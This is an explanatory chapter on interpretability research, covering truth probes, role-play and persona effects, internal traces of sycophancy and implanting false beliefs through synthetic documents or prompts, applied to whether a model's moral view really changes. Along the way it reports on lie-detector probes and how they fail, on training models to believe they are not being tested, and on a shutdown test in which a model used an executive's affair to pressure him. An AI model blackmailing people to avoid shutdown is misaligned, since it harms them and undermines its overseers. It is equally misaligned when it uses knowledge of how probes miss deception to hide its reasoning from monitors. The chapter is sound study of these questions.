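A dinner menu and a verdict that the user supposedly won't see are both text that the model writes for a user, so some researchers examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers behind its answers. If the user's argument about meat changes only what the model writes, the activations might still represent the claim as they did before. The usual tool is a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to tell statements labelled true from statements labelled false.

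### Building a truth probe

The researcher starts with statements that are indisputably true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". She runs each one through the model and saves one layer's activations at the last token, when the model has read the whole statement. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, this gives 8,192 numbers per statement. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose role-play study was described earlier, used 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing collection.

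Next she fits a logistic regression, which computes a score for each statement $x$:

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad P(\text{labelled true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations, and fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low. The list $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often call it a truth direction. Fitting does not change the model's own weights.

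With 8,192 numbers per statement and only 1,600 statements, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. A probe's performance is therefore informative only on statements it wasn't trained on, preferably of a different kind. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

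She repeats this at every layer and picks one where the probe works well on new kinds of statement. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In Llama 3.3 70B, Sturgeon and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.852 at layer 30 but only 0.700 at layer 32. They reported most of their results at layer 30 or layer 56.

The last step is to calibrate the scale, because raw scores have no natural zero and a change of chat format can shift all of them. If $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_T$ are the average scores of the false and the true statements, the calibrated score is

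$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}_F}{\bar{s}_T - \bar{s}_F}.$$

If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim that scores −1 gets a rescaled score of 0.2. That score means the claim lies a fifth of the way from the false average to the true average, not that it has a 20% probability of being true.

A margin score avoids some of this by comparing two answers to the same question. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show the model a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No", each time as if the model had answered. With $\phi(q, a)$ for the probe's score of answer $a$ to question $q$, $a^+$ for the factual answer and $a^-$ for the other, they compute

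$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right].$$

Suppose the question is whether the Earth is larger than the Moon, and the probe scores "Yes" at 2.0 and "No" at −1.5. The question adds 3.5 to the margin. Anything that shifts both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

### Speaking as Darwin

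Sturgeon and colleagues had models play 15 characters: ten real people, such as Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One falsehood Darwin would probably have believed is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because both sets are false today, a truth probe should give them similar scores unless the role affects the scores.

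The study used four methods to get a model to take on each role. The first was a system message describing the character. The second put up to 32 questions and answers about his life in the context, without naming him. The third was fine-tuning on 300 exchanges in character. The fourth, character training, trained the model to prefer the character's replies to its own, and then trained it on passages in which the character describes himself. For comparison, the study included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples (here, bad medical advice) makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects too.

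The system message completely changed what the models said, and Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its identity in character every time. The probe scores changed much less. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the system message and the biographical examples both moved the falsehoods the character believed only 0.033 further towards "true" than the falsehoods he would have rejected. The examples are a weaker test than the message, because Llama adopted the identity only about half the time even when given 32 of them.

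The table shows how training changed Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of false claims the model stood by after a user asked if it was sure and said many experts disagree.

| Training | What the probe figure measures | Change in calibrated score | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Rise in falsehoods the character believed | +0.05 | 14.2% |
| Character training | Rise in falsehoods the character believed, beyond any rise in those he would have rejected | +0.124 (layer 30), +0.201 (layer 56) | 62.3% |
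| Emergent misalignment | Rise in falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise the people behind them | +0.28 | 56% (false claims of all kinds) |

The three probe figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as points on a single scale. The study also compares the first two methods more fairly, by measuring persona fine-tuning at layer 56, in the same way as character training in the table. Persona fine-tuning gave −0.029 and character training gave +0.201, so the ordering holds. After persona fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for truths accepted in the character's era.

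The size of the effect depends heavily on the probe. Character training rotated the model's truth direction enough that a new probe fitted to the trained model pointed in a rather different direction from the old one. The gap at layer 56 was about 0.04 with the old probe, 0.201 with the new probe, and 0.39 with the old direction and a recalibrated zero and one. All three figures are positive, so the model's treatment of these claims probably changed, but they don't establish by how much.

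Sturgeon and colleagues also found that when a system message gave the model a character to play, probe scores fell for every category of statement, including plain truths, but fell least for falsehoods the character believed. Scores for those falsehoods fell by 0.86 less than scores for falsehoods the character would have rejected, in the probe's raw units, which can't be compared with the calibrated figures in the table. The gap was 0.46 when the role came from 32 biographical examples instead, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.56 with character training.

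In Llama, much of this selective protection may come from a context that sounds old or biographical rather than from the particular character. About three quarters of the gap remained when the examples in context were facts about the wrong historical people, and over a third remained with neutral encyclopedia facts. In Qwen 3 8B, neither control produced a gap. The result still fits role adoption better than it fits a model that has taken up a new view of light waves, since a claim can be easier to accept in character and still score much closer to a falsehood than to a truth.

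Probe scores were only weakly related to whether the models defended their claims. Among the fine-tuned personas, a model defended about 7% of the claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The relation broke down for emergent misalignment, where the models defended plain factual errors about as stubbornly as their other claims, though the probe scores of those errors hardly rose. From behaviour alone, a researcher would have concluded that these models had come to believe everything they said, while the probe scores alone would not have shown how unwilling they had become to back down.

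### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions about basic science with nothing else in the context. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and added two examples. The probe's margin on new questions turned negative, meaning that it now scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

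They fitted a second probe to questions about ethics, and its margin reversed in the same way. This is the closest the study comes to the meat example, and it is a reason for caution about such probes. A probe fitted to a model's ordinary moral answers had learned something closer to "this is the answer the model should give here" than to "this is right". The two coincide in ordinary conversation because developers train assistants to give true and decent answers.

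Lampinen and colleagues refitted the factual probe with opposite-day questions among the training examples, still labelled by the facts, so that this trick would not affect it. They then replayed a long conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they measured the margin for general science questions and for questions on the conversation's subject, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective feelings).

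The margin for the science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's subject turned negative in both conversations, even with the more robust probe. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% in an empty context to zero after the conversation. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, though those answers were scored by whether they agreed with the researchers that the model has no conscious feelings, which some philosophers would call unsettled.

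For both conversations, Lampinen and colleagues pasted in scripts from other models as though Gemma had said the words. Gemma can't have been persuaded of anything, so having the claims in its own part of the transcript was enough to reverse the margin. The margin reversed in much the same way when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible.

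The framing of the text strongly affected the margin. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story, requested by the user, about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name, but still much less than after the conversation. The model had the same sort of unusual claims in context each time, so reading them isn't enough to explain the reversal.

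In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. If the arguments had persuaded it, we would expect the margin to settle, or at least to depend on how good the latest argument was. Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign of role-play, and I think that is the best reading of this experiment. The experiment is weaker evidence of role-play in the consciousness and chakras conversations, where the margin moved steadily in one direction.

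The researchers could also partly reverse the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report problems with its replies, and the model criticizes what it said. The margin on chakras recovered a good deal but stayed below zero. Oddly, the margin on general science questions got worse, though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

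### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues found that giving a model a role changes what it says but barely changes how it represents the truth. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation can reverse that representation. The two studies used different models, but differences in how they set up their measurements are more promising explanations for why the results conflict.

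One difference between the studies is where in the text they read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's turn and read its last token. Lampinen and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn. The activations there may reflect whether the answer fits what the model's character has been saying, which matters less when the user makes the statement. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's turn.

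The contexts also differ. A system message such as Darwin's describes a person, and the biographical examples describe his life, but neither asserts the falsehoods that the researchers then test. In the chakras conversation, the model has apparently been arguing for the tested claims for several turns. The probes differed too, since Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to bare statements and Lampinen and colleagues fitted theirs to questions with answers, including the opposite-day ones.

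A third study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), helps to choose between these. The researchers gave three open models system messages such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked them about topics the character is wrong about. They then placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same message, in the model's own turn, and checked which one each probe scored higher. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe of the kind Sturgeon and colleagues used did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.607. A new probe, fitted partly to examples in which the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, reached 0.976.

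This new probe resembles the more robust probe of Lampinen and colleagues. Both included examples of forced wrong answers, and both read activations in the model's own turn. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested the same model, Gemma 3 27B, and their probe never fell below 0.900 on it. So this kind of probe still separates truth from falsehood under a one-line persona prompt, but it can fail after a long conversation. The conversation therefore looks like the main cause of failure, more than the model or where the probe reads activations.

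The claims differ too, which keeps this from being decisive. Whether the Earth is round is a much clearer matter than whether a language model has feelings, and Gemma's answers about consciousness weren't perfectly reliable to begin with. A direct test would take one model and one set of claims, such as Darwin's aether, and cross three choices:

| Choice | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
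| Context | A message that describes Darwin | Five turns in which the model, as Darwin, defends the aether |
| Place of reading | The claim in the user's turn | The answer in the model's turn |
| Probe | Fitted to bare statements | Fitted with forced wrong answers as well |

This gives eight combinations. If the margin turns negative whenever the model has defended the aether, whichever probe the researcher uses and wherever she takes the reading, the assertions in context are responsible. If it turns negative only in the model's turn, the probe is picking up which answer the character would give. If it turns negative only with the simpler probe, the reversal is mostly an artifact of that probe. She could also present the five turns as a transcript of someone else's conversation, which should have less effect, judging by the stories.

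Neither study tested whether a user's argument changes the scores. In the meat example, the user makes the argument and the model only reads it, whereas in the chakras script the model makes the claims itself. Once the model's first reply agrees with the user, that agreement becomes part of the context, and the conversation begins to resemble the ones that reversed the margin.

### What else a probe can pick up

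A probe fitted to true and false statements learns whatever separates them. In the training examples, true answers are usually also the ones a well-trained assistant is likely to give and the ones its instructions call for. Von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicted with one of these other features.

In the test for instruction-following, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The researchers compare a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The probe fitted to bare statements had an AUC of 0.070, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. All but one of the earlier probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B did worse than guessing on this test, and the exception scored every false answer above every true one in another test.

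The likelihood test is more worrying for moral persuasion. Its prompts include examples in which a scoring rule rewards mistakes, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. Some probes did badly on this test because they tracked which answer was likely. In the meat example, such a probe would register a large change whether the model had been persuaded or was only going along with the user, so it would add nothing to what the researcher already knew from counting answers.

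A researcher can check whether a probe is tracking the expected answer by raising the probability of "yes" to 80% without an argument, for instance by instructing the model to answer "yes" to the next question. If the probe's score moves as far after the instruction as after the argument, it is tracking the expected answer.

The new probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because its designers built its training set to separate truth from likelihood and instruction-following. They expect that other confounders remain. Passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in new situations. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" also passed all three tests nearly perfectly, but it scored 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

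To decide which facts a role-playing model should count as its own, von Klinski and colleagues define lying as contradicting what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition is sensible for a safety monitor, which should flag a false claim about vaccines whoever the model is pretending to be. It would not work for moral persuasion, because the default assistant's 30% is its answer before reading the argument. If every departure from that answer counts as insincere, the model can never count as having changed its mind.

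### The user's opinion inside the model

Other researchers have traced the effect of a user's opinion through the layers of a model, mostly with factual questions. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions in which the user said he believed a particular wrong answer. The models gave that answer 63.7% of the time on average.

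To see where this happens, they used the logit lens, a method that takes the activations at an intermediate layer and converts them into scores for the next token, as if the model stopped there. If $l_x$ is the score of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the four options, their measure of the preference for $x$ is

$$\frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}.$$

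The leading option scores 1 and the last scores 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the correct and suggested answers scored about the same in the early layers and separated around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer then scored higher if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's suggested answer scored higher if it did.

Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding what the model learned. Their measurements suggest a slightly different account, in which the opinion shaped the model's answer from the middle layers on, because the correct answer never got ahead when the opinion was in the prompt. A model that settled on the right answer and dropped it near the end would be more like one of Asch's subjects who saw the lines correctly and said the wrong thing aloud. The right answer could still have been present in a form the logit lens can't show.

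They also used activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. Putting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with the opinion cut agreement by 36% in Llama, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. These activations therefore affect the answer, but the result is little evidence of where sycophancy starts, because the swap was at layer 32, the last one, where the model has nearly finished computing the answer.

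The same study found that the user's claimed expertise had almost no effect on the models. Agreement changed by at most 4.4% in any model whether he presented himself as a novice or an authority, and in Llama the activations for the three levels of expertise nearly overlapped. Agreement was 13.6% higher on average when the opinion was in the first person than when it was someone else's. The finding about expertise seems to conflict with that of Shapira and colleagues, who found that much stronger models followed a source more often the more reliable it seemed. Small models may not use information about a source's reliability, or they may treat a user's description of himself differently from a textbook.

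Attention heads can carry a user's opinion from the message to the place where the model writes its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied this process in three open models of seven to nine billion weights. A small set of heads in the early layers carried the user's preferred answer forward, however the user phrased it. Switching these heads off substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. This fits with the later turning point that Wang and colleagues found, if early heads bring in the opinion and later layers turn it into an answer. The study also reports that the mechanism can differ with the form of the user's influence, so the same heads may not carry an argument.

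It is easier to find a signal that correlates with sycophancy than to find what causes sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fitted a logistic probe to each head and each layer to predict whether a reply would be sycophantic, then pushed the activations along the probes' directions. According to Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, the signal was clear in many parts of the model, but steering with the probe's direction had limited success.

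In their own study, Baez and colleagues tested whether a model represents giving in on a fact the same way as giving in on an opinion. In the factual case, the assistant corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user pushes back. In the opinion case, it starts out neutral, then endorses the user's view. They fitted a probe to each case and tested it on the other. The table gives the AUC.

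| Model | Factual probe on facts | Factual probe on opinions | Opinion probe on opinions | Opinion probe on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions have similar internal representations, and a probe trained on one works on the other. In Llama, a probe trained on facts does little better than guessing on opinions. Pushing the activations along each direction showed the same difference between the models. The two directions were nearly the same in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) and almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Most research on sycophancy inside models uses facts, so whether its findings apply to moral views may depend on the model.

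These probes read the activations after the model has written its reply, so they may partly pick up the wording of a concession. Two kinds of concession could be worded differently in one model and alike in another. Baez and colleagues matched the length of the replies and the phrasing of the user's pushback, but they accept that some differences in wording remain. Two models are also too few to show which pattern is usual.

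Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy further, into three modes. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas a linear classifier on the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 on. The perfect separation is impressive only if it holds for situations the classifier wasn't fitted on, since 948 situations are few compared with the thousands of numbers in a typical model's activations. Jain and colleagues also found that the modes emerge at different stages of the computation and use different attention heads, in which case no single layer would show all of them.

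Shapira and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that defer to users are separate from the parts that respond to evidence. They set a very small share of an open model's weights to zero, choosing the ones that supported sycophancy. The model then deferred to users much less and kept most of its other abilities, but it also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the weights were not chosen for that. The weights that mattered most for the two behaviours overlapped considerably. The model seems to use some of the same parts when it learns from a good source, so researchers can't treat activity in the parts that carry a user's opinion as a sign of mere compliance.

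### Probing a moral claim

None of these methods applies easily to the claim that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Fitting a truth probe requires statements labeled true or false, and thoughtful people would disagree about the labels on this question.

One way around this is to use moral claims that few people dispute. Sturgeon and colleagues took a similar approach in their tests of emergent misalignment, using pairs of opposed statements written by another model. "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong" counted as true, and the same sentence with "acceptable" in place of "wrong" counted as false. The instructions asked for the factually correct or morally good stance, so the label "true" covers both. After the bad medical advice, scores for the false moral statements rose by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.29 for denials of historical atrocities, which are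 factually false. In Qwen 2.5 14B, scores for the false moral statements rose by 0.18, so this contrast varies between models.

A probe that ranks "torture is wrong" above "torture is acceptable" could be tracking moral truth as the model represents it, what most people approve of, or what developers train assistants to say. All three agree about torture. They differ on eating meat, which most people approve of even though the training text contains many arguments against it. Uncontroversial examples are easy to label, but they don't distinguish these explanations. The ethics probe that reversed on opposite day is a reason to suspect that such probes track what developers train assistants to say.

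She can still measure change without deciding who is right. For the meat question she computes

$$\phi(\text{meat}, \text{yes}) - \phi(\text{meat}, \text{no})$$

before and after the argument, using a probe fitted to undisputed questions, some of them with forced wrong answers. Suppose the difference goes from −1.0 to +1.2. She then runs the same argument from a user who rejects its conclusion, and the instruction to say "yes" with no argument at all. If the difference is +1.0 after the first and still −0.9 after the second, the probe is responding to something in the argument, and neither the user's wishes nor the expected answer accounts for it. She would want to see it move for battery eggs as well, and hardly at all for the family that hunts deer.

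Even that pattern wouldn't establish that the model's moral view had changed. If moral statements express attitudes, a model may not represent them along a direction fitted to facts. The probe's direction would also need to affect what the model does, and steering tests are discouraging. When Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma's activations toward "yes" before it answered questions about chakras, it said "yes" more often in an empty context but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. The same kind of steering worked as expected in the consciousness conversation. A direction checked in one conversation may therefore represent something different in another.

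Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 70 billion weights or fewer, because outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial models such as Claude or GPT. The effects seem to grow with model size. Lampinen and colleagues found little change in a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, clear reversals at 12 billion and stronger ones at 27 billion. Sturgeon and colleagues found that character training affected the truth scores more in the 70-billion model than in the 8-billion one. Reversals might be stronger still in the biggest models. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra hardly changed their moral answers when users stated bare opinions, and outside researchers can't tell whether their activations also stayed the same or changed without affecting the answers.

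## Reading a text compared with being trained on it

Researchers can change a model's weights until it gives a chosen answer, and then study how the changed model behaves. The experiments on reading don't include such a model for comparison. In the meat example, the researcher could train one copy of the model until it says "yes" 80% of the time with nothing in its context, and show an unchanged copy the user's argument. Both copies would then say "yes" equally often when asked directly. If they also score the same on another test, that test doesn't distinguish a view the model has only read from one in its weights.

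### How synthetic document finetuning works

In synthetic document finetuning, a developer trains a model on generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach models false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To make the documents, a language model first writes several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including background and consequences. It then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each kind, and writes and revises them.

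For each claim, the researchers produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained the model on the mixture much as its developers had first trained it, by predicting the next token. For a generated document with tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P_\theta(d_t \mid \text{tag}, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}),$$

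where the tag is a short marker at the start of each generated document. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.

The training documents contain no user for the model to please, and researchers can later ask about cakes in a new conversation without the documents. If the model answers 450°F there, the change is in its weights. The change could still be shallow, since a model might learn to recite the number but keep writing recipes for 350°F. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well on direct questions as training on many kinds of document, but the varied documents made the claim spread much further into other tasks.

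### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, and they test it in three ways.

The first test measures generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. A model that has learned the cake claim might be asked to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules of a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model then judges whether each answer fits the false claim or the true one, leaving out ambiguous answers.

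To test robustness, the researchers tell the model that it was just trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that assumes the claim, and have Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.

The third test probes the model's internal representations. A truth probe fitted to ordinary true and false statements shows whether the model represents the claim the way it represents true statements. A stricter probe is fitted to find any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

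The researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B: prompting, model editing and document training. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system messages designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another, for instance linking cakes with 450°F. They chose claims from four classes, because a claim that contradicts much of what a model knows should be harder to implant. The table gives an example of each class and the results after document training.

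| Class of claim | Example | Under scrutiny | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed every one |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Detected |
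| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often dropped | Detected |

Model editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, partly because a method designed to swap one object for another can't easily convey a whole story.

The prompted model is the important comparison for a model that reads an argument. Like the trained model, it often used the false claims in its code, advice and estimates, except when the claims were egregious. It often gave up a claim when the researchers told it to scrutinise its beliefs or when Claude argued against the claim. The trained model usually kept the claim and sometimes tried to convince Claude of it.

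So a claim can spread to tasks that never mention it even when the model has only read it in a system message. This weakens the tests with battery eggs and dinner menus. If the model stops suggesting roast chicken after reading the user's argument, it has done what the prompted Llama did with claims it soon abandoned. The tests are still useful when a claim doesn't spread at all, because then it probably isn't deeply held.

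The collapse under scrutiny is harder to interpret. A prompted model can comply by setting the system message aside, as it can with Jeripity Venkata's instruction to use its own knowledge, but the trained model has no such message. The debate is a fairer test, but every claim in it was false, so Claude had the facts on its side. A model that sensibly trusted its prompt about cakes should change its answer when someone points out that the claim contradicts what it knows about baking.

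Slocum and colleagues also told Llama to pretend that a false claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but was poor at maintaining it when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The prompted model showed the same weakness, which makes it more likely that it was complying and had only accepted the claim as a working assumption.

After either prompting or document training, the ordinary truth probe mostly scored the false claim as true and the true one as false. To test a stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which claims had been implanted. It picked out most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones that came from document training. But a probe's ability to detect a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers examined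 what one such probe relied on, they found features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. Their generated documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting an odd style.

Even a lasting change can fail some tests of belief. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating that law.

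### What training ignores

Training a model on documents provides a benchmark for how deep a belief change is, but not for how reasonable it is. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the training documents to attribute their claims to real institutions, invented institutions or no particular source, and the model learned the claims about equally well. But Shapira and colleagues found that models reading a claim in a prompt followed it more often when the source seemed reliable. The studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that a model can be more discriminating about text it reads than about text it trains on.

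Warnings didn't help much either. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document, saying that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims, even though the same model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

Training did fail to instill a lasting belief when the model was playing a role. The researchers trained it on conversations in which the system message gave the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the message, the model no longer went along with the claim. They attribute this to the training changing how the model plays a role but not how it usually answers. Sturgeon and colleagues found something similar with historical characters, whose outdated beliefs barely affected the model's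 representation of the truth unless the training was extensive.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Document training requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They wanted it for safety tests, where a researcher might need the model to believe, for example, that it isn't being tested.

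They used documents like those of Slocum and colleagues, but covered many claims in one run and put the relevant claim in front of each document. In the formula above, the claim $f$ takes the place of the fixed tag:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P_\theta(d_t \mid f, d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}).$$

This trains the model to continue a document as if the claim were common knowledge whenever the claim is in its prompt. The researchers also included documents about true claims, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the marked part with falsehood. They added ordinary requests too, with either no claim or an irrelevant one. They then tested the model, a version of Qwen3 8B, on claims it hadn't been trained on.

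Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the claim without attributing it to the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about the unseen claims, the belief rate was 0.09 before any training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points.

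The same generator wrote the training claims and these test claims, which probably makes the model look better than it is. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The 0.09 for the untrained model doesn't mean that it ignored the prompt. In a separate test, it went along with the claim in 30% of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. When it followed a false claim, it usually said where the claim came from. If a model writes "according to the information provided, Apple was founded in 1995," a researcher can see from the reply that it is following the prompt.

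Naming the source is a less clear sign when the text is an argument. A model might reply "Your argument convinces me that it's wrong", just as a person convinced by a book often mentions the book. A clearer sign is a reply that attributes the verdict to the user without endorsing it, such as "on your view, it's wrong". A model may also leave out the source because its developer trained it not to discuss its instructions, so the omission proves little.

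Pushback still weakened the new beliefs. The researchers asked the model about a claim, said that reliable sources contradicted it, and told the model to correct itself. At the end, the untrained model asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model did so in 47%. Models trained in the ordinary way, on documents about one claim each, were more resistant to pushback.

The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. After similar training, it acted on the unseen claims about 90% of the time, but it named the prompt as the source so often that its belief rate stayed at or below 0.2. It mostly seems to have learned to follow the marked part openly.

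### Looking for the word "false"

A model can learn to stop mentioning its prompt without treating the claim any differently, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations. They used a refinement of the logit lens described earlier, called the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, which estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the model's final activations. It then converts $J_\ell h_\ell$ into scores for the next token. This gives a clearer view of which words the model's computation favours, including words the model never writes.

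The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. In the untrained model, the count averaged 0.534 over the middle layers just after a false claim and 0.007 just after a true one. In the model trained to believe its prompt, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so it no longer seemed to register the false claims as false.

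Some of that drop had little to do with the claims, because training had made the models less likely to register any falsehood in a system message. When the researchers put false statements in the system message outside the marked part, the count was 1.74 in the untrained model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. A model might also leave out these words because it goes along with a claim without assessing it.

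The lens didn't predict which claims the trained model would keep under pushback. It did so moderately well after further training with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded replies that acted on the claim without naming the prompt. Claims that produced more words of falsehood then survived pushback less often, with a correlation of −0.37.

This extra stage raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it makes the rate harder to trust. They rewarded the model for almost exactly what the belief rate counts, so it could score higher by no longer mentioning the prompt, however it treated the claim. The same warning applies to developers who train assistants against sycophancy. If they reward a model for ignoring users' bare opinions, its score on a test of such opinions is only weak evidence of how it treats users in general.

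The lens check can't be applied directly to the meat example because "wrong" is on the list of words that mark a false claim and is also the verdict in "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong". A model that accepted the claim might produce the word as readily as one that rejected it.

### Training a moral view

Slocum and colleagues studied only factual claims, and they list normative beliefs as an open question. Sutradhar and Roger came a little closer to studying these by giving a model goals. Their model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without any goal, the trained Qwen3.6 27B used the affair to pressure him in 11 of 60 conversations. This rose to 23 of 60 when the system message told it to put practical results above ethical concerns. When the same goal appeared in the marked part, as a fact about the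 assistant, the figure was 14 of 60, close to the rate without a goal.

So telling the model to pursue a goal affected its behavior, but telling it that it already had the goal did not clearly do so. This is a weak test of whether the method can implant values, because this was the model that mostly treated the marked part as a quotation.

Training a model on documents to give it a moral view would be difficult from the first step, which is to describe a world where the claim is true. A world where cakes bake at 450°F has different recipes from ours, but a world where eating factory-farmed meat is wrong might have all the same facts, since people who think it is wrong believe they already live in that world. The documents could describe the animals' suffering, but training would then implant a factual premise. They could also describe a society where everyone takes for granted that eating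 factory-farmed meat is wrong, but the model might learn only that people there condemn factory farming. A researcher could test for this by asking the trained model both what most people think and what it thinks, and checking whether only the first answer has changed.

The three tests of depth would also need changing, though generality would carry over easily because the eggs, the menu and the town's grant already test it. Internal representations are a problem because there are no agreed labels for contested moral claims. Robustness isn't always desirable, since a model that follows the reasons should return to its earlier verdict on meat when someone refutes a premise.

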